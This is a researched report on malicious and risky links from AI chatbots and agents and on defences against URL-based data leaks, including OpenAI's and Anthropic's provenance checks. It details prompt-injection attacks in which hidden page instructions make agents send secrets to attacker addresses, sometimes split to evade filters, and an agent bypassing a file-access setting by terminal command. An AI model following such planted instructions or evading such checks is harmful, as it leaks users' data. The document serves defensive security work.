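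Netcraft used more ordinary questions in its June 2026 test, asking ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of some of the world's largest banks and retailers. The 2,905 answers contained 20,706 links. About 58 of the links (0.28%) were malicious, and they appeared in 1.7% of the answers. Perplexity returned the most malicious links. The overall share of malicious links is close to the 0.36% of cited domains that Zhang's team found to be malicious in 2025.

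According to Netcraft, the danger has moved from invented domains to sites that attackers already control. That is plausible, because the assistants in the 2026 test searched the web and those in the 2025 test did not. But the 34% from 2025 counts domains that the brands didn't own, most of them inactive, so it can't be compared with the 0.28%, which is a share of links.

Large brands are the easiest case for the popularity rule because their real domains rank high and most imitations don't. The rule would probably have stopped the misspelled Wells Fargo domain that Copilot suggested. But in 2025, Rashid saw Perplexity give a different fake Wells Fargo page as its top link. The rule would have accepted that page because it was on Google Sites, a free service under google.com.

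### Shopping questions

The most recent of these audits concerns online shops. In September 2026 Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset. The questions included whether a brand ships abroad and what its regional websites are (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*).

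Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports that about 9% of 6,795 chatbot answers included a risky site. The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there, 34% mentioned it without a warning and 9% advised against it. About 5% of all answers therefore recommended a risky site.

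Podqi's figures are higher than Netcraft's partly because it used a broader definition. It counted shops that impersonated a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned domains that a fraudster might later take over. It also counted sites that the chatbot warned against. The rate fell from 12% in the first round of questions to 7% in the second, so it may not be stable. Podqi wrote the questions itself and has a commercial interest in the result.

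Answers to questions about regional shops and international delivery included a risky site most often, in 16% of cases. Some answers included invented regional shops for brands that had none. In one, Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official Stüssy shop and guaranteed that its goods were genuine. Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for smaller ones.

### Whether fraudulent shops rank high enough to pass

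The published accounts give no popularity ranks for the shops in Podqi's test. Very few of the malicious domains that Mashood and Nabeel studied ranked in Tranco's top 500,000. But their sample came from security scanners, which may not flag a shop for selling counterfeits, and it contained only recent domains, which have had less time to attract visitors and links than a shop that has traded for years.

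Some fake shops may stay online long enough to outlast the delay caused by Tranco's averaging. The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and Android Authority reports that fraudsters put up copies of its website for customers who were still looking for it. In June, TechSpot reported that the scam-checking service Ask Silver had found ChatGPT linking to these copies and to fake versions of the website of Dunelm, a British home-furnishings shop. A copy of Russell & Bromley's site put up soon after the collapse could have been online for months by then.

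Getting enough traffic is harder. In the earlier example where the busiest domain gets 10 million lookups a day, a shop would need about 33 lookups a day in the list maker's data to reach rank 300,000. The list maker sees only part of the internet, so the shop would actually need more visitors than that, but one that advertises widely might get them. Recommendations from chatbots would bring it more visitors.

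A developer could also let in more of these shops by choosing a longer list, such as the whole of CrUX, because a shop needs far fewer visitors to appear there than to enter the top million. An abandoned shop's domain might pass the check without attracting any new customers if a fraudster bought it while it still had its old rank.

Anyone with Podqi's list of risky sites could check how many would pass a popularity cut-off by looking them up in the Tranco lists for September 2026. The test should also include the official shops of all 151 brands, since a cut-off that blocked the fraudulent shops might also block some of the smaller brands' real ones.

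## Cases of harm on popular domains

An attacker who can publish a page on a well-ranked domain doesn't need to raise the rank of a new domain. Some attackers open an account with a hosting service, while others break into a site, take over a forgotten subdomain or buy a domain that already has visitors. Attackers can also use a trusted site, without changing it, to redirect people elsewhere or collect stolen data. In every case the link passes the popularity rule, because the rank belongs to the domain regardless of who controls the page.

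### Phishing on hosting platforms

Free hosting is the best measured of these routes. Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues (2026), in *PhiShark2026*, scanned 33,387 phishing pages that were online between April and August 2026. Of these, 15,086 (45%) were on free hosting services. The share was 47% for addresses from OpenPhish, a feed of reported phishing addresses, but only 18% for those from a list kept by Turkey's Cybersecurity Presidency.

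The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* gives a much lower figure, 10%. The Center counted 4,251,720 phishing attacks between May 2025 and April 2026, of which 432,990 used a subdomain reseller, a service that gives customers names under its own domain. The Center counts reported attacks, while Çolhak's team kept only pages that still loaded and that their software could screenshot. If pages on free hosts stay online longer than others, that would raise the share the team found. The team also says its two feeds don't cover all phishing.

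Even the lower figure weakens the best result for the popularity rule, Mashood and Nabeel's finding that 99.7% of malicious domains ranked outside Tranco's top 500,000. They counted registrable domains, so a hosting service with thousands of phishing pages would count once at most. If each page counted separately and all the hosting services ranked in the top 500,000, the rule could stop at most 55% of the phishing pages in Çolhak's collection and 90% of the attacks in the Center's.

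Strutt and Piscitello (2026) explain in *Phishing Landscape 2026* that attackers like these services because companies trust base domains such as pages.dev and windows.net, and therefore every customer's account under them. Some platforms also offer AI tools that can closely copy a brand's page, including a working login form. Attackers' preferred platforms change from year to year. Phishing on Google's Blogspot fell between the 2024 and 2025 studies, and growth in 2026 came from other providers, so a developer who excluded the most abused platforms would have to keep revising the list.

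### Malware from a real ChatGPT page

AI companies publish their users' material too. OpenAI lets people set up a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with its own name and instructions, and gives it a page on chatgpt.com. *Real ChatGPT pages are being abused to deliver malware* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Huntress uncovered. Attackers created a custom GPT called "Plus 5.6", which sounded like an official model. Some victims reached it from a sponsored Google result for "ChatGPT".

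The bot answered every message by saying that ChatGPT was having problems and offering a link to a "backup domain". The link led to a page on Google Sites that imitated a Cloudflare security check and persuaded visitors to run a command on their own computers. The command installed software that let the attackers search files, watch the screen and use the webcam.

Huntress investigated at least 40 incidents connected with the Google Sites address, but could confirm the custom GPT as the starting point of only two. OpenAI removed one of the bots on 25 September 2026, and two days later the researchers found another. Both links in the chain would have passed the popularity rule, since chatgpt.com and google.com are among the world's most visited domains.

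Attackers had already used other features of the same services. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes a Mac user who searches for how to free up disk space and finds shared ChatGPT and Grok conversations near the top of the results. The attackers had steered each conversation towards harmful instructions and then published it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse Shared Content for ChatGPT Phishing Campaign* describes another campaign, in which pages made with ChatGPT's code-rendering feature sent visitors to a fake download. These campaigns targeted people, but an agent with command-line access could presumably follow the same instructions.

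### Break-ins at legitimate sites

When attackers break into a website, its visitors keep coming and its rank stays the same. Recorded Future's *GrayCharlie Hijacks Law Firm Sites in Suspected Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) describes a group that added scripts to hacked WordPress sites, including those of law firms. The scripts sent visitors to fake browser-update pages or to fake checks like the one in the ChatGPT campaign. Both installed remote-control and data-stealing software. The group is suspected of reaching the law firms through something they shared, such as a supplier.

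Estimates of how much phishing uses hacked sites depend on how researchers classify the domains. The Cybercrime Information Center judged that attackers had registered 2,295,824 of the 3,103,438 phishing domains in its year of data to use for phishing, leaving 26% classed as compromised. In its figures for May to July 2026, that share was 19%. Strutt and Piscitello count every domain as compromised unless they find signs of malicious registration, so both shares include any domains that attackers registered without leaving such signs. The shares also include customers' pages on hosting platforms, if the totals include those platforms' domains.

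Hacked sites also go unnoticed for longer. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) reports a median time to detection of 86 days for compromised domains and 16.3 days for maliciously registered ones. Blocklists are therefore slowest to catch the kind of harmful site that a popularity list is most likely to include. However, many hacked sites belong to small businesses, as the security vendor's record of mistaken blocks showed, and the popularity rule would reject most of those because they have too few visitors.

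### Forgotten subdomains

Organisations often rent space from a cloud company and create a DNS record that points one of their own subdomains to it. If they later give up the space but forget to delete the record, somebody else may be able to claim the space and control what the subdomain shows.

In February 2025, hijackers took over a subdomain of cdc.gov, the site of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), through a test application the agency had abandoned on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Hundreds of addresses advertising pornography and a football match appeared on the subdomain and rose in Google's results because of the CDC's reputation. Portal and Burton (2025), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Hijacking Forgotten DNS Records Enable Scam Actor*, traced the takeover to a group they call Hazy Hawk, which had struck dozens of major organisations since at least December 2023, including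 the University of California, Berkeley, the accounting firm Deloitte and Australia's health department.

The links led some visitors to scams and fake apps. A visitor on a home connection went through a series of malicious pages that depended on the device and location. A visitor using a VPN, which hides where a connection comes from, saw only a message about an anonymous proxy. Software that checks links from a data centre could easily get a harmless page too.

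According to Portal and Burton, finding these abandoned records takes skill and a large store of passive DNS data, which should limit the number of attackers. But EdScoop's *Threat actor hijacked subdomains at 30+ major universities, researcher found* reports that security consultant Alex Shakhov discovered 34 hijacked subdomains at universities including MIT, Harvard and Stanford. The subdomains carried pornographic spam, which Google had indexed.

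A subdomain can also point to another domain that later expires. An msn.com subdomain pointed to the domain of an old Martha Stewart promotion. A spammer registered the expired domain for a few dollars and could then send email as MSN.

### Domains that change owners

The domain polyfill.io supplied a free script that helped older browsers display modern pages. Website owners added one line to their pages, and each visitor's browser fetched the script from the domain. Funnull, a little-known company, bought the domain in February 2024. Cloudflare (2024) found traces of malicious code from 8 June onwards, and researchers disclosed the attack on 25 June. The altered script sent some visitors on mobile phones to betting and adult sites.

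Early reports put the number of affected websites at 100,000, but that was only the default limit on results in the researchers' search tool. cside's *Web Supply Chain Attack Explained* (2026) counts more than 490,000. cside sells protection against such attacks, but the internet-scanning company Censys independently found 384,773 affected hosts on 2 July 2024.

The sale of polyfill.io would not have changed anything a popularity list measures, because the same websites kept sending browsers to the domain. An agent's link check might not have looked up polyfill.io. It would have approved a link to a news site, and the page would then have loaded the script from polyfill.io without another check.

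Popularity also made the domain harder to block. By some estimates nearly 4% of all websites used it, and Cloudflare did not block it outright for fear of breaking them. Instead, it rewrote the references on its customers' pages to point to a safe copy. The registrar, Namecheap, suspended the domain on 27 June. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Funnull in May 2025, citing its links to investment scams with more than $200 million in reported losses. A year later, 61,593 pages still referenced polyfill.io.

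A domain can also expire while software continues to trust it. Simon Willison, a programmer who collects cases of data leaks from AI systems, describes such a case in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building AI agents. Salesforce had a list of sites its pages could load images from, and one domain on it had expired. Researchers registered the domain and showed that hidden instructions could make the agent send customers' contact details there inside an image address. Salesforce corrected the list in 2025 and added a check on the links its agent produces.

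A popularity list might have worked better than Salesforce's fixed list, since an expired domain that loses its visitors eventually drops out of the rankings. But a domain that still receives automatic requests, as polyfill.io did, may stay in them.

Neither case shows how often ranked domains change hands. Portal and Burton say attackers have hijacked tens of thousands of domains since 2020 by exploiting faulty records of which servers answer for a domain, but they don't say how many of those domains were popular.

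### Redirects through trusted sites

Some websites have an open redirect, a page that forwards visitors to any address written into the link. In January 2025, Hazy Hawk used one on the University of Bristol's website to send people to a subdomain it had hijacked from the tyre maker Michelin. A popularity check on the link would have covered only the university's domain. The journalist Brian Krebs described spammers using open redirects on US government sites in 2016.

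Hazy Hawk sometimes sends visitors through more than one site before they reach the scam. In November 2024, the group took over a leftover French government site for the Olympic Games and redirected its visitors to a subdomain of js.org, which gives programmers free web addresses. The group had somehow taken that subdomain from its owner, and used it to send people on to the scam. Other Hazy Hawk links passed through Blogspot pages or link shorteners such as Bitly and TinyURL, which redirect visitors by design.

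Redirects can also leak data. Willison describes how the security company Aim Labs found a way to extract private information from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. Microsoft let Copilot's pages load images only from approved domains, but one of those, under teams.microsoft.com, had an open redirect. A request for an image at that domain could therefore be redirected to an attacker's server, carrying the data with it. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it. OpenAI gave open redirects as its reason for not relying on a list of well-known sites.

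### Services that record data for anyone

An attacker may not need their own server to collect leaked data. Webhook.site, which programmers use for testing, gives anyone a free address and shows them every request sent to it. In November 2025, PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* reported that the site was on the default browser allowlist of Antigravity, Google's coding agent.

The security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity's agent using a web page that posed as a programming guide and contained instructions in tiny text. When a user asked the agent to follow the guide, it collected code and passwords from the user's project and opened a webhook.site address that contained them. A setting should have kept the agent from reading the password file, but the agent got around it with a terminal command. The attack worked only if the user had turned on the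 browser tools, but PromptArmor says it found three other leaks that didn't need them.

This was a demonstration, and PromptArmor reports no real victims. It didn't tell Google about the flaw privately before publishing, because Antigravity already warned new users about data leaks. Willison notes that Google listed such leaks as a known issue it was working to fix.

Google did not use a popularity ranking to choose its allowlist, but a popular site can receive data in the same way. Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, allowed images from docs.google.com, a domain that would pass any popularity cut-off. Willison explains that Google Forms, which is on that domain, saves data sent to it in a URL, so an attacker could create a form and read what the assistant sent. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the problem by January 2026.

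### What stricter versions of the rule would catch

A developer could tighten the popularity rule by ranking full hostnames, checking a link's final destination, or removing hosting platforms from the list. The table shows how each change would affect the main cases, assuming the registrable domain ranks well.

| Case | Rank the full hostname | Check the final destination | Remove hosting platforms |
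|---|---|---|---|
| Fake ChatGPT model | No, it shares chatgpt.com with the real service | No, it stays on chatgpt.com | Only by removing chatgpt.com itself |
| Hacked law-firm sites | No, unless the page is on a new subdomain | Sometimes, if the check triggers the script | No |
| CDC subdomain | Probably, since a disused test site would have no rank | Yes, if the scammers don't recognise the checker | No, unless the software sees that the subdomain points to Azure |
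| Polyfill | No, the script's own hostname was popular | Sometimes, but the redirect worked only on phones and once per device | No |
| Bristol redirect | No | Yes, if the check follows every step | No |
| Webhook.site | No, if that hostname ranks | No, the first request delivers the data | Yes, if the developer treats it as one |

Ranking full hostnames helps most with phishing pages on services that give each customer a subdomain, because a page that went up yesterday would have no rank of its own. Most of the current lists can supply full hostnames, as Le Pochat and colleagues show, though Radar can't. But every legitimate subdomain would also need enough visitors of its own. A plumber's site on Weebly would fail, and a university library's catalogue might too. Subdomains of large companies would also take up places on a list of a million names, leaving fewer for everybody else. CrUX is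 much longer, so it has more room.

Attackers can sometimes avoid the stricter ranking. Amazon's storage service lets a customer's name appear in either the hostname or the path. After taking over one organisation's storage in March 2025, Hazy Hawk put the name in the path, so its links had a hostname that many other customers shared. A hijacked subdomain may also become popular, since spam that appears in Google's results might attract the few thousand visitors needed to enter Umbrella's ranking.

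Removing hosting platforms would stop more phishing, but it would also block an uncertain number of legitimate pages. Suppose an agent meets 10,000 links, of which 28 are malicious, the rate in Netcraft's 2026 test. If 45% of the malicious links and 2% of the legitimate ones are on hosting platforms, the change blocks about 13 malicious links and 199 legitimate ones, so 6% of the blocked links are malicious. If only 10% of the malicious links are on platforms, that share falls to 1.4%. The 2% is a guess, and Çolhak's collection can't be used to estimate the real figure because the team deliberately chose about as many legitimate pages on free hosts as phishing ones.

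Some platforms cannot be removed from a popularity list without also removing other services. On a list of registrable domains, Google Sites shares an entry with Google Search and Google Docs. A developer who ranks hostnames instead can remove sites.google.com alone, but cannot do the same for custom GPTs because they have no hostname of their own.

Checking the final destination means visiting the site, which defeats the main advantage of a popularity list, a quick lookup without contacting the site. The software also can't treat a change of host as a warning sign. Among sites outside free hosting, Çolhak's team found that the final host differed from the one in the link for 23.3% of legitimate pages and 14.4% of phishing pages. The software would have to look up the new domain's rank instead, and would block a legitimate link if, for example, a well-known company forwards its old address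 to a new site that isn't on the list yet.

When an address contains private data, the software must check the destination of each redirect before requesting it. If it follows the redirects to the end and only then checks the domain, the attacker's server has already received the data. Checking first would have blocked the leak through Microsoft's redirect, provided the attacker's server was unranked, but not the leak through Google Forms, which involved no redirect.

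## Systems that check where an address came from

Software can stop a leak like the one through Google Forms only if it checks the whole address, not just the domain. Several makers of AI agents now do this with a provenance check, which is based on where the exact address came from, such as the user, a search result or an independent crawl of the web.

### OpenAI's record of public addresses

In January 2026 OpenAI described the check it applies when ChatGPT or one of its agents opens a page or loads an image. If an address was already public, independently of a user's conversation, it is unlikely to contain that user's private data. The check has four steps:

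1. A crawler, a program that explores public web pages as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, the software looks for that address in the crawler's record.
3. If it finds an exact match, the agent can open the address without asking anyone.
4. If there is no match, the software either tells the agent to try another website or shows the user a warning.

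The warning shows the full address and states that opening it may send information from the conversation to another site. The user can then decide whether to open it.

OpenAI reached this design in stages, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Embrace The Red, a security researcher's blog. The researcher reported leaks through image addresses in early 2023. OpenAI added a first check that December but did not explain how it judged an address safe. The researcher found ways around the check and found that the Mac and iPhone apps didn't use it. OpenAI added stricter protection around August 2025. As the researcher understands the current design, once a user types an address, ChatGPT also accepts it for the rest of that chat.

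The check, which OpenAI calls Safe Url, also covers the company's Atlas browser and Deep Research tool. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) presents it as a second line of defence, since most of the attacks OpenAI knows about fail when the model refuses to cooperate. Others succeed, including a malicious email that outside researchers reported in 2025, which worked in half of their tests.

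Google uses the same principle in Chrome. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that an address written by the model could leak private information, so a fixed rule restricts such addresses to "known, public URLs".

### OpenAI's case against lists of well-known sites

OpenAI considered allowing only well-known websites but rejected this as a complete solution. One of its two reasons is that trusted sites can redirect to other sites, as in the cases at Microsoft and the University of Bristol.

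Exact matching prevents most leaks of this kind even if the software checks only the first address. If an attacker persuades an agent to add private data to the destination in an open redirect, the whole link becomes an address that the crawler hasn't recorded. The owner of a recorded link could later redirect it to a hostile page, but the agent's request would still contain no private data.

The second reason is that a strict list produces too many warnings. People visit far more than a handful of famous sites, and OpenAI argues that frequent false alarms get them into the habit of clicking through without thinking. The studies of AI search support this. At the rate Kirsten's team found, a popularity rule using Tranco's top million would interrupt the user about six times if an agent opened 40 links from Google's AI Overviews during a task.

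In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say how often its check interrupts people. Some legitimate addresses will have no match, such as those of pages published a few minutes ago, parcel-tracking pages and documents shared by private link. An agent looking for flights may have to put the user's travel dates in an address. This sends information from the conversation, but the task requires it. Exact matching can't distinguish such an address from one that leaks data, so the user has to decide.

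### Anthropic's rule for web_fetch

Anthropic's web_fetch tool, which lets its Claude models read web pages, can open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. When the tool came out, Willison (2025) hoped it would accept addresses only from the user's messages, but found in the documentation that it also accepted them from several other sources.

*How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes a rule in Claude's chat app that accepts exact addresses that the user entered or that Claude's search tool returned. This is close to what Willison had hoped for. In July 2026 a researcher reported a gap in this rule, and Anthropic closed it by no longer letting the tool that fetches pages follow links in those pages.

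Developers who build their own products on Claude get a broader rule. Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of the current documentation, lists the sources from which the standard interface, the Messages API, accepts addresses by default. In Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs agents for customers, the web fetch tool could open other addresses until 7 October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

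| Where the address has appeared | Messages API, by default | Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|
| A user's message | Accepted | Accepted |
| A search result | Accepted | Accepted |
| A page the tool fetched earlier | Accepted | Accepted |
| The output of a tool that the developer runs | Accepted | Refused for tools such as a command line |
| Only the developer's standing instructions | Refused | Refused |
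| Only Claude's own output | Refused | Refused |

The fourth row shows the main weakness of the default settings. If a developer gives Claude a tool that runs code, Claude can write a program that prints an address, and that address then counts as having appeared in a tool result. Anthropic warns developers about this and provides a setting, url_sources, that can exclude the tool. The same setting can exclude links from fetched pages, so a developer can recreate the chat app's stricter rule by accepting only addresses from user messages and search results.

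The tool also refuses an address that seems to contain a password or an API key (a password that programs use), unless the key appears in the developer's instructions or the text of a user's message. A key that Claude found in a file or an email doesn't qualify.

Since 20 October, administrators have also been able to limit web_fetch to chosen domains across an organisation or switch it off. In Managed Agents, Anthropic applies these limits to redirect destinations as well as the original link, which partly addresses OpenAI's first objection to lists.

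A small developer could copy Anthropic's rule more easily than OpenAI's, which requires a crawl of much of the public web. For Anthropic's rule, the software only has to store the addresses from the user's messages and search results and compare each new address with them. But Claude can't open a page using a correct address it learned in training until the user or a search supplies that address, whereas OpenAI's software can if the crawler has recorded it.

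Both checks should usually stop an agent from opening a phantom domain, since a name a model has just invented is unlikely to be in a crawler's record or a search result. This protection can fail once an attacker buys the domain and a search engine finds the new site. Anthropic's rule also covers only what the tool opens, so Claude could still write an invented address in an answer for a person to click.

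### The same links under three checks

Suppose example.com ranks 500th on Tranco and lets anyone create a form that stores whatever it receives. An attacker creates a form, then hides instructions on a web page telling the agent to open `example.com/form?entry=` with the user's email address added at the end.

The popularity rule accepts the link because example.com ranks 500th, and the attacker then reads the email address in the form's records. OpenAI's crawler may have recorded the form's basic address, but it hasn't recorded the version containing this user's email, so the exact match fails. Under Anthropic's rule, the tool refuses to open the completed link because it appears only in Claude's own output. To publish the completed link where a crawler or search engine could find it, the attacker would already have to know the email address.

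A public phishing page gives nearly the opposite result. Suppose a criminal registers a domain, publishes a copy of a bank's login page there and gets it indexed by search engines. The page's address contains no private data. If OpenAI's crawler has recorded the address, the exact match succeeds and the agent may open the page automatically, unless another protection blocks it. Anthropic's rule accepts the address if Claude's search returned it. The popularity rule rejects it because the new domain has no rank, but would accept the same page on Google Sites.

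| Link | Popularity rule | OpenAI's check | Anthropic's chat rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data added to an address on a listed domain | Accepts | Finds no match | Refuses |
| Phishing page on a new domain, found by crawlers | Rejects | May accept | Accepts if search returned it |
| Phishing page on a popular hosting service, found by crawlers | Accepts | May accept | Accepts if search returned it |
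| Village school's public page, on an unlisted domain | Rejects | Accepts if recorded | Accepts if the user or search supplied it |
| Flight search on a listed site, with the user's dates | Accepts | Probably finds no match | Refuses if Claude wrote the address |

Search engines do return some malicious pages, as Luo's and Zhang's teams found, and Anthropic's rule would accept any that Claude's search tool returned.

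### An experiment on agents' outgoing requests

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, measured how easily a web page could make an unprotected agent send out private data. The team, from eBay, ran a small open-weight model, qwen2.5:7b, on their own computers. They put a secret, such as an API key, in the text the model could see and asked it to summarise a page containing instructions to send the secret to a server they controlled.

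The instructions were in the page's title, description, main text or links. In half of the runs the agent reached the page through redirects, which made little difference. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88%), and in none of 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer gave no sign of the leak.

The team also tried splitting the secret over several requests, to get past filters that inspect each request separately. The agent contacted the server in 77% of these runs, compared with 99% when it sent the secret all at once. Sensitive data appeared in the first request in only 26% of runs, down from 97%. The paper gives a figure of 16% for the first three requests together, which can't be right under its own definition, since those three include the first.

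They then tested each defence 30 times against the version of the attack that put instructions in the main text and used no redirects.

| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Telling the model never to follow instructions from web pages | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| The instruction and the tags together | 57% | 57% |
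| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| "Redirect detection" | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" in the address | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text in the address | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist's perfect score is little evidence that popularity lists would work as well. The allowlist contained only four domain names, three of them belonging to an imaginary company, and the team deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was clearly outside it. A list of a million popular domains would include services where an attacker can collect data, such as Google Forms. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could also use hacked sites, hijacked subdomains or open redirects on trusted domains.

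The evidence for redirects is weaker still. The paper's abstract recommends "redirect-chain analysis", but the experiment didn't test whether tracing redirects would stop such leaks. The defence blocked numerical IP addresses, eight domain endings such as .xyz and .top, and paths containing words such as "collect" or "steal". The attacker's domain ended in .net, and the sample requests in the paper have "collect" in their path, so that word probably triggered the block.

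The last two rows of the table are also hard to interpret. A filter that inspects finished requests should not affect how often the agent attempts them, yet attempts fell from 100% to 23% and then to zero. Lan's team suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when a filter is active, but they don't describe how the model could detect the filter.

The comparison between the two kinds of defence is more convincing. More than half of the attacks still succeeded when the defence relied on the model following an instruction, while a rule outside the model blocked every request that broke it, no matter how thoroughly the page had misled the model.

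The experiment didn't include either provenance check, but both would probably have blocked its attacks, because adding the secret to the attacker's address produces an address that isn't in any public record or earlier message. Splitting the secret wouldn't help the attacker, because each piece also produces a new address.

Lan's team proposes a more thorough form of provenance tracking, which they didn't build or test. The software would mark everything that came from a web page and follow its influence through the agent's work. If marked content affected an outgoing request, the software could block the request, ask the user or record it for later review. The tracking would cover the instructions behind a request as well as the address.

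The 88% rate is probably higher than the rate for commercial products, because the model was small, the secret was in plain view and the agent had almost no protective instructions. Lan's team argue that more capable models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but they tested only one model. OpenAI reports that most known attacks fail against ChatGPT, which suggests that safety training can outweigh this effect.

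### Leaks through a choice of public pages

A provenance check reduces how much data an agent can leak through an address, but not to zero, because the agent's choice among public addresses can still reveal something to whoever runs the pages. If an agent opens one of two pages depending on a private fact, the owner of both pages learns the answer to one yes-or-no question. A single choice among n pages reveals at most log₂ n such answers, or about ten for 1,000 pages. Without the check, an agent could add private text to an address and leak a whole sentence in one request.

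Embrace The Red reports that OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in its technical paper and suggests storing each page for a few minutes or refusing to open the same address twice in a session. Either measure would limit how much an agent could convey by repeatedly choosing which addresses to open. Developers using Claude can cap the number of pages the tool fetches, but Anthropic sets no cap by default.

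OpenAI offers a stricter option, Lockdown Mode, for people at particular risk. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves the company's network. A page's owner therefore can't see which page the agent chose. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that the mode disables Deep Research and ChatGPT's agent mode. OpenAI still doesn't guarantee that the mode will prevent every data leak, for instance through connected apps.

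### What the makers promise

OpenAI says its check is meant specifically to keep an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through an address. It says the check doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy, that it won't try to deceive the user or that it contains no harmful instructions. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* notes that even in this stricter mode, hostile instructions in a stored page or an uploaded file can make an answer less accurate.

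Anthropic also describes its rule as reducing the risk of leaks. In mid-2026, Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warned of "residual risk" and advised against using the tool where Claude handles sensitive data alongside untrusted content. It suggested that developers worried about leaks switch the tool off, limit the number of fetches or restrict it to known safe domains. The last suggestion brings back a domain list, in addition to Anthropic's rule. However, a company choosing a few sites for a particular task can examine each one, which nobody can do for Tranco's top million.

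Chrome uses separate protections against hostile pages. Parker describes a classifier that checks every page the agent sees for hidden instructions, alongside the browser's usual scanning for scams. A second model reviews each action the agent proposes and can veto it. This model sees only a description of the action, not the page's text, so an attacker can't give it instructions directly. Chrome also asks the user before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or completes a purchase. These measures could stop some attacks from an indexed phishing page, but a public address is no evidence that the bank named on the page owns the domain.

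## Trials of ownership, age and reputation checks

A copy of a bank's login page is dangerous because the bank doesn't own the domain. WHOIS, the public directory of domain registrations, can identify a domain's owner, but privacy rules such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation now hide many owners' names. Liu and colleagues counted 8,034 disputed blocks in which the security vendor's customer claimed to own the domain, and they expect hidden names to make such claims harder to confirm. Software can instead infer the owner from other websites, or judge a domain by its age, its ending or its past behaviour.

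### Tracing evidence to a government website

Liu's team built a system called IOBHunter to find public evidence that a real organisation uses a domain. IOB stands for "indicator of benignity". The system searches the web for the domain, and a language model reads each result. A page counts as evidence if it connects the domain to a legitimate organisation or app and doesn't come from a site where anybody can post.

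The system then determines whether to trust the site that published the page. It trusts government websites without further checks. For any other site, it runs a new search to find out who vouches for it, and stops after three rounds by default.

For example, the vendor had wrongly blocked hillcrestfoods.com. A search found the company in two business databases, Datanyze and ZoomInfo. A second round of searching found Datanyze on the California attorney general's website and ZoomInfo on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's. IOBHunter therefore accepted both databases and, because they listed the company, accepted its domain too.

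The last step is weaker than it looks because a government page can confirm that a database company exists without confirming any entry in its database. An attacker who got a false entry into ZoomInfo might therefore pass the check.

The team tested IOBHunter on past reports for which a web search had found possible evidence. The vendor had accepted 66,639 of these reports as mistaken blocks and rejected 669.

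| Vendor's decision | Trusted evidence found | No trusted evidence found |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted: the site was legitimate | 45,591 | 21,048 |
| Rejected: the block was right | 359 | 310 |

The paper reports a precision of 99.22%, so nearly all the domains with trusted evidence were legitimate. But a system that approved every domain in this test would have scored 99.0%, because so few of the reports were rejected. The more informative result is in the second row, where IOBHunter found trusted evidence for 54% of the domains that the vendor was right to block. Of those 359 cases, 336 were real organisations' websites that attackers had broken into, and 17 involved security tools with both legitimate and malicious uses.

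IOBHunter found trusted evidence for 68.6% of the legitimate domains tested (its recall), according to the paper's summary, although the counts give 68.4%. Most of the domains it missed had evidence only on social media, which IOBHunter ignores because attackers can post there too. The test left out legitimate domains for which the search had found nothing. The 45,591 successes are about 38% of all the reports the vendor accepted.

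### Two months of flagged domains

In a live trial from 1 March to 1 May 2025, the vendor flagged 15.1 million registered names. Checking all of them would have cost too much, so the team removed those that matched known malicious campaigns, which left 1.07 million. Only 16,033 of these had usable search results, and IOBHunter found trusted evidence for 6,571.

The vendor's researchers confirmed that 4,338 (66%) of the 6,571 domains were wrongly blocked. Another 2,051 (31%) were compromised sites, and 182 (3%) were errors, mostly because the language model had invented evidence. Liu's team count the compromised sites as successes because IOBHunter identified their owners correctly. They would be failures for an agent deciding whether to open a link, which would raise the error rate from 3% to 34%. The rate for ordinary links should be much lower, because the vendor already suspected every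 domain in the trial.

No improvement to the search would solve this problem. If an attacker breaks into a dentist's website and adds a page that steals passwords, the dentist still owns the domain, and every directory that lists the practice is still correct. Even a perfect ownership check would return the same result before and after the break-in. To separate compromised sites from mistaken blocks, the team had to add evidence of harm, such as warnings from more than five scanners on VirusTotal.

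IOBHunter is also slow for an agent to use. One search took 35.5 seconds on average and cost 3.5 cents, so checking 40 unfamiliar links one after another would take about 24 minutes and cost $1.40. Saving earlier results would reduce both the time and the cost.

### Links from company websites

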